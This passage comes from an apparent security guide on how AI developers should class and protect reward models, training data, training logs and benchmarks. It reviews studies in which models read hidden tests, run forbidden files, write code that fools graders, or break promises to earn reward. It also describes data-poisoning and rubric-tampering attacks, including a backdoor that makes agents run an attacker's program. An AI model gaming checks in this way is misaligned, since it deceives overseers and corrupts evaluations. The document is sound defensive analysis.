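A developer should keep the reward model used to train its products both secret and unaltered. Integrity matters more, because a fault in a grader spreads to every model trained with it. The case for secrecy is less clear and depends on who might read the grader, which could include the model in training.

### How a score changes the model being trained

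Suppose the example developer asks its model to write a login page. The model can give answer 1, which is secure, or answer 2, which has a security flaw. Its weights produce a number for each answer, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and a standard formula turns the numbers into probabilities:

*p*₁ = exp(*z*₁) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂))

Both numbers start at 0, so each answer has a probability of 50%. The reward model gives answer 1 a score *r*₁ of 0.9 and answer 2 a score *r*₂ of 0.1, and the average is 0.5. A simple training rule then moves each number according to how far its answer's score is from the average:

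new *z* = *z* + *p* × (*r* − average score)

This raises *z*₁ to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and lowers *z*₂ to −0.2, so the probability of the secure answer rises to 60%. After ten such steps it is 92%.

If an attacker swaps the two scores, the result reverses. After ten steps the model gives the flawed answer 92% of the time, although the attacker never touched its weights or the training program. In real training, the program adjusts the weights that produce these probabilities. The same weights also affect answers to other questions, so a wrong score for one kind of answer can change many others.

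### Two faulty rewards at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accident of this kind. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward signal for "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

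The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers without the personality, and some of the model's outputs that mentioned goblins ended up in the training data for later models. OpenAI removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, although it never offered the Nerdy personality.

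A more serious case began on April 25, 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check, as Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports. The main grader can therefore lose its effect even if nobody alters it. Developers need to protect the settings that combine graders' scores as carefully as the graders themselves.

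Users noticed both faults because the behaviour was odd. Someone who altered a reward on purpose could choose a less conspicuous effect.

### A tampered rubric

Many developers use a language model as a judge and give it a rubric, a written description of what makes a good answer. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much damage a person could do by editing only the rubric.

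The researchers' judge compared pairs of answers for which the better answer was already known. Some pairs were a benchmark for checking the judge's rubric. Others, the target set, represented the material the judge would work on later. A second model rewrote the rubric over several rounds to fix the judge's mistakes. The researchers secretly listed some of the judge's correct decisions on the target set as mistakes, so that fixing them made the judge worse. They chose the final rubric from the versions that did at least as well as the original on a sample of the benchmark.

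In the worst of four cases, the judge's accuracy on the target set fell from 82.6% to 54.7%, little better than chance, while its accuracy on the benchmark rose from 68.6% to 70.6%.

Ding and colleagues then trained models on the judge's decisions in two milder cases, where the edits had lowered the judge's accuracy by 9.5 and 7.1 percentage points. An independent judge preferred these models to ones trained under the original rubric only 24% to 43% of the time. One edited rubric favoured refusals and very short replies as the safest answers, and the model trained with it refused harmless requests.

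The usual safeguards helped little. A majority vote among three judges recovered at most 3.7 points, and a second benchmark made no difference in the worst case. Human reviewers who compared the rubrics blind tended to prefer the edited ones. A second person's approval might therefore not stop such an edit, and a hash computed after approval would not reveal it. A better check would be to run the old and new rubrics on a sample of real training answers and have people examine every decision that changed.

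The experiment used fairly small models, and the attacker needed sample data from the target set. Even so, it shows that a grader can pass its tests and still damage the models trained with it.

### Poisoned preference data

An attacker can also corrupt a reward model through its training data, the record of which answers people preferred. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to score answers from 1 to 5 and planted a trigger in some of its training examples. They also trained an "attacker's model" to put the trigger in every answer. Poisoning 1% of the judge's data with a single trigger word tripled that model's score. When they poisoned 10% of the data and could choose which examples and scores to change, the model's average score rose from 1.5 to 4.9. An attacker who could only plant text on the web, without controlling its score, still gained about 20%.

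Tong and colleagues also found a cheap defence. Averaging the weights of separately trained judges removed almost all of the backdoor's effect.

Researchers disagree about how much poisoned data an attacker needs. *SAFER* (2025) cites work in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor, and *GREAT* (2025) cites successful attacks with 1% to 5%. But *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who can only add examples may need many of them. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models and found that larger ones did not always resist poisoning better.

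How successful a poisoning attack appears also depends on how success is measured. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned to favour answers with a negative view of AI. After training, a Pythia model favoured the attacker's answer on 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%, and a Qwen model did so on 99.6%, up from 1.3%. But on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with Pythia and 7% with Qwen, so the models had learned the poisoned examples much better than the general attitude behind them.

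Even the lower figures would be serious for a model with millions of users, so preference data needs the same integrity rating as the reward model trained on it.

### What outsiders could learn

Someone who steals a reward model can run it privately on any number of answers and look for bad ones that score well. The main model may have learned to give the same kinds of answer, so the thief learns where to probe the product. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) demonstrates such a search on published reward models. As with stolen closed weights, an attacker who has the file can calculate which small changes to the text will have the most effect, and so find wording that reverses the reward model's preference. A rival could also use the stolen reward model to train its own model and avoid paying people to compare answers.

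These harms are smaller than those from theft of the closed weights, because the thief still doesn't have the main model and the developer can train a new grader for its next model.

### What the model in training could exploit

A grader may also need to be kept secret from the model it scores. A model being trained to write software may open files and run commands. If it can access the scoring code, it can get a high score without doing the task.

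In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) measured how often leading models look at a grader they can access. They took 89 computing tasks and added to each a folder containing its tests and a correct solution. A note in the folder explained what the files were for, and a monitoring program recorded every access. Five models attempted each task with no warning and then under each of four different instructions. The table shows how often they opened the planted files.

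| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to exploit a possible information leak | Told not to open tests or solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
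| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

The first column should be interpreted carefully, because nobody had told the models to leave the folder alone. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The second column is more worrying. Roth and colleagues consider it the most realistic, since a developer can forbid cheating in general but can't name a leak it doesn't know about. Specific prohibitions worked much better, but not perfectly. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but it ran the files in it, reasoning that running them might be allowed.

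Secrecy and integrity controls prevent different kinds of cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, but a model could still write code that recognised a test and returned the expected result. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero. It also lowered scores on the ordinary versions of the tasks, because models can legitimately use tests to find their mistakes. A developer can get some of both benefits by showing the model a few tests and keeping others hidden for the final score.

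Both experiments used finished models. The risk is greater during training because each successful trick earns a reward and becomes more likely. But models do not always find one. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to exploit a flawed scoring system during training.

Leaks occur in practice. *Avalon-M1* (2026) records 305 fixes to 114 collections of training tasks in one project. Some public collections revealed the names of hidden tests or left the correct solution in the project's history. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model's developer ran each submitted solution in a separate environment, so that the model could not tamper with the checking program, and deleted project history that might reveal the answer.

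A model may not even need to read the grader if it has learned elsewhere what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an OpenAI o3 checkpoint on invented documents. The first copy's documents described company leaders who wanted honesty and a grader that rewarded finishing the task. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

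With a checkpoint from late in training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. None of these checkpoints had gone through safety training, so a finished product might behave differently. The result still suggests that developers should keep descriptions of their graders out of the training data.

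### Why store reward models separately?

SP 800-218A doesn't explain why it recommends separate storage for reward models, but the experiments above suggest some reasons. A model in training needs access to its working files, and storing the grader elsewhere keeps the model from accessing it. Separate storage also makes it less likely that someone will accidentally include a rubric in the next training dataset.

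Separation also limits human attackers. An insider who can edit the training data should not be able to edit the grader too, because an unaltered grader might give low scores to the behaviour that the poisoned data produces. The developer needs separate permissions for the data and the grader, since keeping them in different folders is not enough if the same account can open both. The developer also needs a scoring service that accepts answers and returns only scores.

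### The case for publishing reward models

Researchers have published many reward models, so others can inspect and compare them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests several, including one with a deliberate backdoor, and finds that the backdoor reversed 92.5% of the preferences the model had originally got right. *SAFER* examines the internal features of reward models to find bad preference labels. Ding and colleagues used two published reward models, Skywork and Beaver, as independent judges of their results. If these models had been secret, outsiders would have had to trust the developers' descriptions of them.

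Supporters of openness can also argue that secrecy gives limited protection, because a model in training receives a score for each answer and gradually learns what the grader rewards. If the grader is published, people might find a flaw before training exposes it. On this view, a reward model belongs in the integrity-only class, like a public key.

The argument is convincing for research models, whose purpose is to let others study them. It is weaker for a grader in commercial use. A model that learns only from scores needs many attempts to find an exploit, during which the developer can watch for suspicious results, but a model that reads the scoring code may find one at once. Publication also helps attackers immediately, while the developer may need weeks to retrain a product after someone reports a flaw. The developer could get much of the benefit of openness by letting a few outside experts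 examine the grader privately.

### A secret rubric that auditors can check

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a compromise for public agencies that use AI to help assess research grants. Applicants who knew the rubric could write proposals to suit it instead of proposing better research. But they also need some assurance that the agency judged everyone by the same rules. The design works as follows:

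1. The agency signs a list of hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software, and puts the list in a public log.
2. It hashes each application as submitted. It then removes hidden text, which could contain instructions to the AI, records anything suspicious and hashes the cleaned version.
3. A trusted execution environment loads the model and rubric, and the processor signs a measurement of what it loaded.
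4. The model scores the application. The protected environment signs a record that links the scores to the application, model and rubric.
5. An auditor checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the public list.

The auditor can thus detect a substituted rubric or an altered score without reading the rubric. A panel of people makes the final decision.

If the rubric is short, someone could guess its exact wording and confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the published hash. The agency can prevent this by hashing the rubric together with a long random number that it keeps secret. Applicants may also learn something about the rubric by studying which proposals win.

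Bicakci stresses that the checks do not show that the rubric is fair or that the model's judgement is sound. The checks also depend on the processor's manufacturer and on whoever maintains the list of approved hashes, ideally an independent body. The proposal is a design and includes no measurements of its cost or speed.

Before training, an AI developer could give an auditor the hash of its reward model, then sign each batch of scores during the run. The auditor could then confirm that the same grader scored the whole run. Someone would still have to examine the grader itself, since an auditor who saw only hashes would have approved the edited rubrics in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

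### Recommended classes

A **production reward model** belongs in the confidentiality-and-integrity class. A reasonable FIPS 199 rating is:

SC production reward model = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, LOW)}

Graders need a high integrity rating because one altered grader can change every model trained with it, and restoring the grader does not repair those models. Their confidentiality rating is moderate because disclosure makes cheating and attacks easier, but the developer can replace a disclosed grader. Their availability rating is low because an outage delays training but does not interrupt customers' service. The same ratings suit the private rubrics and scoring scripts that the developer uses in training.

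A **published research reward model** belongs in the integrity-only class:

SC published reward model = {(confidentiality, NA), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

A public grader needs moderate integrity protection if researchers mainly use it for experiments, since an altered copy would spoil their results. It needs high integrity protection if companies train products with it. Those companies can't make the grader secret again, but they should verify their copies and prevent the model being trained from changing the grader or running it to test answers in advance.

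## How should training data and training logs be classed?

All training data needs integrity protection, because a few hundred planted documents can be enough to give a model a backdoor. Only some of it needs secrecy. A closed model's training log needs both secrecy and integrity protection, because rivals could use it to learn how to build a similar model, and investigators need a record that nobody has altered.

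### Which training data needs secrecy

The harm from disclosure depends on where the data came from.

**Public web text** is available to anyone, so a leaked copy does little harm. The developer's filtering rules may still need secrecy. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional attack, intelligence operatives learn how the company filters its data, then flood public code repositories with poisoned code that will pass the filters. Web text can also contain people's private details, so a developer should check for them before treating a collection as public.

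**Licensed data**, such as a newspaper's archive, belongs to someone who sells access to it. If it leaked, the seller would lose customers and the developer could be in breach of contract.

**Commissioned data**, such as example conversations, costs money to produce. A rival with a copy could train on it for nothing.

**Personal data**, such as patient records or customers' conversations with a model, can harm the people it describes if it leaks, and a leak can't be undone.

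Reasonable FIPS 199 ratings for the example developer's closed model would be:

| Training data | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | NA | HIGH | LOW |
| Licensed data | MODERATE | HIGH | LOW |
| Commissioned data | MODERATE | HIGH | LOW |
| Sensitive personal data | HIGH | HIGH | LOW |

Access controls and encryption protect training data from theft as they do other data. But Sherman (2025) points out in *Securing data in the AI supply chain* that these measures do not stop poisoning. An attacker who plants text on a public website does not need to break into the developer's systems, because the developer collects the text.

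### How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large models would then be hard to poison, because developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

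The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 of these documents to each model's data. The attack failed with 100, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

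Spot checks would rarely find so little poisoned data. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the collection holds 260 million documents, and a person who read 10,000 randomly chosen documents would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

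However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into a product. In a separate experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test whether a poisoned behaviour survives later training on clean data, and they used a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents read like ordinary technical notes and stated that file paths containing a certain company's name called for a command that downloads and runs a program from the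 attacker's website.

The researchers gave the finished agents requests containing such paths and let them try each request 32 times. The largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of the requests. Capability tests after pretraining did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

This attack took about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, using a rare string of characters as the trigger. The agent issued the command for 20% of requests with 500,000 documents and for 1.4% with 2,500, based on one training run for each amount. So 250 documents may not be enough for every kind of backdoor, but a clean final stage of training does not reliably remove a backdoor.

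### How poisoned text reaches the training set

Most planted text never gets as far as a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They worked with stored copies of web pages so as not to post anything on live sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived when a program extracted the text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

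0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

They also trained models on comments that favoured one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, but models with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models more likely to keep the backdoor. The first experiment measured a mild preference, while Hu and colleagues tested an exact command, so it is still unclear how size affects poisoning in general.

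An attacker can also tamper with a dataset distributed as a list of web addresses by buying an expired address and putting new content there for developers to download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that this could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, for about $60. The dataset's publisher can prevent this by including a hash of each file, so that developers can reject any file that has changed.

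Those hashes do not help with text that was already poisoned, so developers also need filters. They also need auditable records of what data they used and where it came from, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend. The training log contains some of those records.

### What a training log reveals

| Item in the log | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|
| Settings | The model's structure and much of the training recipe |
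| Data order | Which sources the developer uses, in what proportions and at what stage |
| Loss at each step | How well the recipe works |
| Errors and restarts | Which methods failed, and where the hardware is weak |
| Sampled outputs | What an unreleased model can do, and possibly passages it memorised from private data |
| File paths, account names and stray passwords | How to break into the developer's systems |

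Some items reveal more in combination. If the settings give 100 million tokens per step and the last log entry is for step 100,000, the model trained on 10 trillion tokens.

The useful parts of a log are also small. Loss values for 100,000 training steps, at 4 bytes each, take up 400 kilobytes, compared with a terabyte for the closed weights. The settings might fit in a photograph of a screen. A limit on outgoing data that would delay theft of the weights by weeks would not noticeably delay theft of the loss values.

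### Why a small extract can matter

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, defines algorithmic insights as techniques or pieces of design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. These include methods for pretraining, for later training and for running finished models. The definition excludes weights, general knowledge that is already public and raw datasets, though a new way of cleaning data counts as an insight.

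A weight file can stay on a few guarded servers, but an insight spreads through a company as people use it. A thief could get the same training recipe by copying code, stealing an internal document or talking to an engineer who might reveal it. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind modern language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

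Insights are valuable because they reduce the computing power, or compute, that a developer needs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are *t* months ahead needs less compute than its rival by a factor of

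2^(*t*/8)

which is about 2.8 for one year and 8 for two.

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 60 per year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. These were the switch to transformers from an older design and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. That balance can be stated as a short rule, which is to increase both in equal proportion. Most of the other changes they tested saved less than half the compute.

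A rival would therefore learn little from most entries in a log, but a few could be very valuable. Before the balancing rule was public, a rival who saw the model sizes, token counts and final losses from enough of a developer's runs might have worked it out.

A stolen insight is less immediately useful than stolen weights because the thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers, but they can apply it to every model they train afterwards. The insight loses its value once others discover the same thing, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say may take weeks or years.

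### RAND's insight security levels

RAND defines five insight security levels (ISLs), which use the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. Each ISL includes the measures of the matching level for weights and adds others:

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intrusions on important computers |
| ISL2 | Sharing of sensitive research only within the teams that need it, and exit procedures for departing staff |
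| ISL3 | Formal sensitivity labels, separate compartments for different insights, limits on copying and screen capture |
| ISL4 | Access to the most sensitive insights only for two or more people together, strict rules on foreign travel |
| ISL5 | Work on insights only at approved secure sites, and no staff who work in more than one of the top compartments |

The central principle is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know all of it. For example, a developer could let the engineers who repair hardware see the training log's records of errors and restarts but not of the data mixture.

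The 20 experts RAND consulted largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about expensive physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding against radio signals, and about whether the security gained at the higher levels justifies the lost productivity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgement to each company. A company might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights.

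The ISLs are about secrecy, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss integrity only where it affects secrecy. One of their examples is poisoned training data that makes a deployed model collect or pass on a company's insights when triggered.

### Why logs need integrity

After a break-in, a developer's engineers need the training log to find out which data and settings changed and which checkpoints predate the attack. An intruder could delete the entries that show this, so the log needs integrity protection, as audit information does in NIST's guidance on cryptographic keys.

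Outsiders may also want proof of how a developer made a model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how governments could check that nobody is secretly conducting a large training run. Each data centre would keep a registry of what its chips had done, and inspectors would rerun part of the declared work to see whether the results matched. The registry's owner may itself have a reason to falsify it.

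*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem by having a neutral platform keep the records. A developer submits its data, starting model and settings, and the platform trains the model. During training, the platform records the inputs, software environment, results and logs, then hashes and signs them. Developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record. In tests, the system reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files. It is a prototype that supports only a few simple types of training, so a developer of large language models could not use it yet.

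### A log of four chained entries

A developer can make its own log tamper-evident by chaining the entries together. The program computes each entry's hash from the entry's text *e* and the previous hash:

*h*₁ = H(*e*₁), *h*₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₂), *h*₃ = H(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₃), *h*₄ = H(*h*₃ ‖ *e*₄)

Suppose an intruder uses an engineer's account to add 250 poisoned documents, and later edits the second log entry to hide the addition. The table shows the effect, using invented four-character hashes.

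| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Text after the attack | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run starts with dataset version 12 | 7c1e | Unchanged | 7c1e |
| 2 | Account 31 adds 250 documents | b940 | Account 31 adds 0 documents | 2fd8 |
| 3 | Run restarts from step 40,000 | 05a7 | Unchanged | e61b |
| 4 | Run ends, final weights saved | d3f2 | Unchanged | 98c4 |

If the intruder changes only the text, the second entry no longer matches its stored hash, b940. If the intruder also replaces that hash with 2fd8, the third entry no longer matches its own hash, 05a7, which the program computed from b940. So the intruder has to replace the last three hashes. The log is then consistent again, but it ends in 98c4 instead of d3f2.

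Only someone who has kept the hash d3f2 where the intruder cannot reach it will notice the changes. The developer should therefore regularly send the latest hash to an outside organisation or a public log. If it does so every hour, an intruder can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries. An auditor who has all four original hashes can also see that the changes begin at the second entry. Restoring the original text requires a backup.

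### Proving a record without publishing it

A developer may want to prove later what its log contained without disclosing it now. It can do this with a *commitment*. The developer joins the log *L* to a long secret random number *r* and publishes only the hash:

*C* = H(*r* ‖ *L*)

Nobody can learn anything useful about the log from the 32 bytes of *C*, and the random number prevents guessing, as it does for the grant agency's secret rubric. Suppose a regulator asks two years later whether the model trained on a dataset since found to be poisoned. The developer privately gives the regulator *r* and *L*, and the regulator recomputes the hash. If the result equals *C*, the log has not changed since the developer published the commitment.

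With a small change to the chain, the developer can prove a single entry and keep the rest secret. It first hashes each entry with its own random number, and then chains those hashes:

*c*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ ‖ *e*ᵢ), *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *c*ᵢ)

The first link is *h*₁ = H(*c*₁), and the developer publishes *h*₄. To prove the second entry, the developer gives the regulator *e*₂, *r*₂ and the hashes *c*₁, *c*₃ and *c*₄. The regulator computes *c*₂, rebuilds the chain and checks that it ends in *h*₄, without seeing the text of the other three entries.

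A commitment does not prove that the log was true to begin with. A dishonest developer could write two logs, publish a hash of each and later disclose whichever suited it. Regulators could prevent this by requiring exactly one commitment for each numbered run. They would still need a check, such as the partial reruns that Scher and Thiergart propose, to test whether the log is true.

### One exposed log and some published ones

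In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Within minutes it found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations, secret access keys and details of the company's internal systems. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

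These were logs of the running service, and Wiz did not mention any training logs. The case still shows how much sensitive material can collect in a routine log. The exposure also threatened integrity, because visitors had full control of the database and could have altered or deleted entries, including any traces of their own visit.

Other organisations publish training records on purpose. In 2022, Meta released its engineers' logbook from the training of OPT-175B, a language model. The research group EleutherAI published the code, intermediate checkpoints and optimiser states of its Pythia models. Souly and colleagues used these to resume training a Pythia model from its halfway point and add poisoned data, so they did not need to do a full training run.

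Publishing makes sense for these models because their developers want others to learn from the methods. A developer that plans to publish can also remove passwords and personal data first, which DeepSeek had no chance to do. Published logs still need integrity protection, because an altered copy would mislead the researchers who rely on it.

Reasonable ratings for the two kinds of training log are:

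SC closed model's training log = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

SC published training log = {(confidentiality, NA), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

The closed model's training log is rated high for confidentiality because it records much of how the developer trained its strongest model, and a leak could not be undone. A log that reveals only well-known methods could be rated moderate. The log's integrity rating is moderate because editing it does not change the model, although an edit can hide an attack or mislead the engineers planning the next run. A developer that must use the log as evidence for a regulator should rate its integrity high.

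## How should evaluation data be classed?

All evaluation data needs integrity protection, because a wrong answer key or a faulty scoring program produces a wrong result. Some of it also needs secrecy, for two reasons. A test stops measuring ability once its questions and answers get into a model's training data, a problem known as *contamination*. And some tests of dangerous capabilities contain information that could help people cause serious harm.

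### How contamination distorts scores

A model that has trained on a test question may remember the answer instead of working it out, so its score overstates how well it will do on new questions. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for direct evidence of this in four published base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training stages. They gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the correct answers, although none of this was in the input. Two of them also reproduced the benchmark's misspelling "examble".

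The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer. They checked 20 benchmarks this way, then recalculated each model's average score, giving no credit for leaked questions. The table also shows how much of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, each model reproduced.

| Base model | Share of HumanEval reproduced | Average score | Average without credit for leaked questions |
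|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

If leaked questions earn no credit, ERNIE, which also reproduced 34.6% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, drops from first place to last. But that is harsh, because a model could have solved some of those questions without memorising them. Suppose that only a share *f* of the lost points came from memory, and that *f* is the same for every model. ERNIE's average is then 85.17 − 16.62*f*, and Hy3's is 79.86 − 1.31*f*. Hy3's average is higher when *f* is above about 0.35, so ERNIE then loses first place. The method can also miss questions that a model has memorised but does not write out, so a low count doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated.

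*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) is more reassuring, concluding that contamination raises scores but seldom changes rankings. Xiao and Cheng compared 47 published models' answers to the original questions of four benchmarks with their answers to paraphrased versions. A model that has memorised the original wording should do worse on the paraphrase. The models ranked in almost the same order on both versions, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

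The two findings are compatible. Xiao and Cheng studied older models, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and found little difference in contamination between them. They also added a model deliberately trained on one benchmark's test questions, and it fell 17 places when they switched to the paraphrases. Qin and colleagues' four models were contaminated to very different degrees. Stable rankings are also little help to a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, because that decision may depend on the score itself.

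Contamination can be accidental. The developers of Soofi S, a German and English model, meant to include paraphrased questions from the training sets of 25 benchmarks in its data. GPQA has no training set, but its publishers had released the whole test under the default label "train", so an automated program collected it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the model's score on the hardest part of GPQA rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 during the last part of pretraining, which looked like normal progress. Outsiders found the mistake by reading the published training data.

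A model can also learn about a test that is supposed to be hidden. Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets computing tasks and checks the results with tests that the model cannot see. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for this task, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although nobody had given it those ranges. While solving 63 tasks normally, it mentioned hidden rules in nine, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in one. An AI judge made these counts, and a model might guess some rules from general knowledge, so this evidence is weaker than a word-for-word copy of a question.

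### Ways to keep a test out of training data

**Held-out questions** are the simplest method. The developer writes its own questions, keeps them off the web and bars the teams that collect training data from opening them. This is expensive, and everyone who handles the questions could leak them. Even without a leak, the test can lose value if the developer tries many versions of a model and always keeps the one with the highest score, because this gradually fits the model to those particular questions.

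**Marker strings**, also called canaries, protect tests that are on the web. The publisher puts a long random string in every file so that developers can discard any document that contains it before training. The string can also show that a developer didn't do this, because a model that can complete it has almost certainly seen it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains that the publishers of the benchmark BIG-bench put such a string in each task so that people could detect whether a model had trained on it.

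But filtering is voluntary, and the string protects only copies that still include it. Someone who posts a question on a forum will probably leave the string out. Searching for the question's wording doesn't solve the problem either. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes Chinese translations of benchmark mathematics problems that turned up in possible training data. Some had been changed to ask for a number derived from the original answer. The translated problems shared almost no wording with the benchmark but would still have taught the model the answers. The developers used an AI judge to find and remove them.

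**Encrypted answers** keep web crawlers from collecting readable text. The publisher encrypts the answers, or the whole test, and gives researchers the password. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends password protection together with strict filtering for marker strings. If the password is public so that anyone can run the test, anyone can also decrypt the answers, including an AI agent that can search the web and run code. The protection also ends once someone posts a decrypted copy.

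Models with web access can come across leaked answers during a test. Anthropic corrected its results for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, after improved checks flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the problems, the model still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

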